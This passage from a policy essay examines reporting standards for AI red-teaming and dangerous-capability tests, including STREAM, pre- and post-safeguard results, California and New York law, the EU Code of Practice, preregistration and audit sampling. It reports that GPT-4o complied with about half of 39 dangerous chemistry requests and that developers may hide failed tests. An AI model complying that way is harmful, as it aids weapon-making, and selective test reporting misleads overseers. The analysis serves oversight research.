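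The template has no field for why the search stopped or for earlier failed tests. Kaur separately recommends that developers register the types of harm, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria before deciding whether to release a model. This would commit developers to a standard for a planned test but would not reveal earlier tests.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a more developed reporting standard, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its checklist includes the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, and the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. It also covers what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, whether the developer registered this in advance, and how long the developer's staff had to interpret the results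 before release.

STREAM covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) about chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to other subjects, such as cybersecurity, would be fairly easy. Extending it to red-teaming would take more work, because a red team, unlike a benchmark, can stop at any point. The checklist also has no item for abandoned tests or for failures before the reported result. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the checklist assesses reporting quality, so a poor test could meet the standard if the developer described it fully.

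In the FAR.AI paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue that developers should report results both with and without safeguards. A clean result with safeguards on could mean that the safeguards work or that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. A new jailbreak could expose a serious capability in the first case but would expose very little in the second.

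Bowen and colleagues illustrate this with four models from 2024. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, each answered 70–75% of multiple-choice chemistry questions correctly. But GPT-4o complied with about half of 39 dangerous chemistry requests, while o1 complied with 10–15%. The two models seemed to have similar chemistry knowledge, so they differed mainly in their willingness to help. The sample is small, with o1's rate amounting to only four to six replies, and the paper does not treat the figures as definitive.

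A survey of company reports in early 2025 found that OpenAI's report on o1 gave results both for a version that seldom refused and for one with safeguards. Anthropic reported only the first kind of result, and Google only the second. Meta's statement on chemical and biological risks was too vague to tell which version the company had tested.

Bowen and colleagues argue that a developer needs more than one argument for safety, even if the first is convincing. If a model can't help to make a weapon, the quality of its safeguards still matters because the developer will need them for a more capable model later. Strong safeguards, in turn, don't remove the need to plan for their failure. Results from the model without safeguards also help readers interpret a null result, because they serve as a partial positive control. If that model completes most of the tasks, then impossible tasks can't explain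 why attackers failed on the protected version. This control doesn't show whether the attackers were skilled enough to get past good safeguards.

### What the law requires

California has the most specific American rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must do so by the time they release a new or substantially modified model.

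The law does not mention the number of attempts, the reason for stopping or tests of superseded versions. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Many red-team findings fall below that level.

Another provision bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that presented the last of 20 tests as if it were the only one might violate this rule, but the law does not specify whether leaving out the other 19 would by itself be a violation.

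New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments signed in March 2026 align the act with California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers replaced much of the act's text with California's, including the definition of covered models, but kept several original provisions. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules, so it could still ask developers to count failed and superseded tests.

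The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols", as Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) note in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. The details are in a Code of Practice, which the EU published in final form in July 2025. Companies that sign it send their model reports to the EU's AI Office. The Code's second draft would have required developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards, but Bowen and colleagues, who quote that draft, warned that later drafts might drop this. Such a comparison would help readers interpret a null result, but it would not reveal that an earlier version had failed the same test.

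### Objections to disclosure

A red-team plan can fix the budget and the success criterion and commit the team to publishing, while leaving the choice of attacks to the testers. They need this freedom because they often find weaknesses by following up something unexpected, which a detailed plan could prevent. Psychologists had a similar worry about registration, fearing that it would lead to dull papers with no room for discovery. But Registered Reports let researchers add analyses that were not in the plan, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. A red-team plan also needs to cover only the confirmation test. For discovery work, it is enough to report the number of campaigns and their results.

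The risk of helping attackers is a better reason to limit what the public sees than to keep no record. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give hazardous details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. California's law usefully requires developers to describe what kind of information they redacted and why, as far as security permits, and to keep the full version for five years.

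Vishwarupe and colleagues would also make the permitted claim depend on who can check the evidence. Their proposal concerns papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, and has three levels:

- **Public:** Anyone can rerun the test, and the paper may draw the usual conclusions.
- **Controlled:** Only a confidential panel or approved auditors see the sensitive material, and the paper may make strong but qualified claims.
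- **Restricted:** Nobody outside can check the evidence. The paper may mention the result as context but may not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

Authors could exaggerate the danger of their material to avoid scrutiny, so reviewers would check the level they chose. The same principle would suit red-team reports, because developers could keep dangerous methods secret but would have to claim less if they showed the methods to nobody.

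A confidential register could apply similar safeguards to plans. The developer would deposit each plan before testing, and the register would publish only the number of plans and whether each had a result. The number is essential because a developer could otherwise report selectively by depositing ten plans in secret and revealing only the one that led to a clean result.

A developer can also manipulate the counts by splitting one long campaign into a hundred "trials", calling a failed test a rehearsal, or never registering it. Clear definitions help with the first problem, but catching the others requires an auditor with access to logs that the developer can't alter. Suppose the logs contain 100 test runs and the developer has left five out of its report. An auditor who checks 20 runs at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one omission, and one who checks 45 has a 95% chance. But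 if the developer has left out only one run, checking 45 has a 45% chance of finding it. One hidden failure can change the conclusion, so the auditor should compare the whole list of runs with the report, even if there is time to read only some of the transcripts.

Outside audits can also be reported selectively. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that public reporting on them is inconsistent, and that developers' reports often mention evaluators only in general terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers reviews by outsiders working inside a company, describes options that range from publishing a detailed report to keeping the review's existence secret. What to publish was still in dispute in October 2026, when a Reuters headline cited in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) described "a fight over what gets made public" in independent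 reviews. If a developer can choose among these options after seeing the findings, it will tend to report good results in detail and say nothing about bad ones. The developer and the auditor therefore need to agree, before the review begins, on what they will publish.
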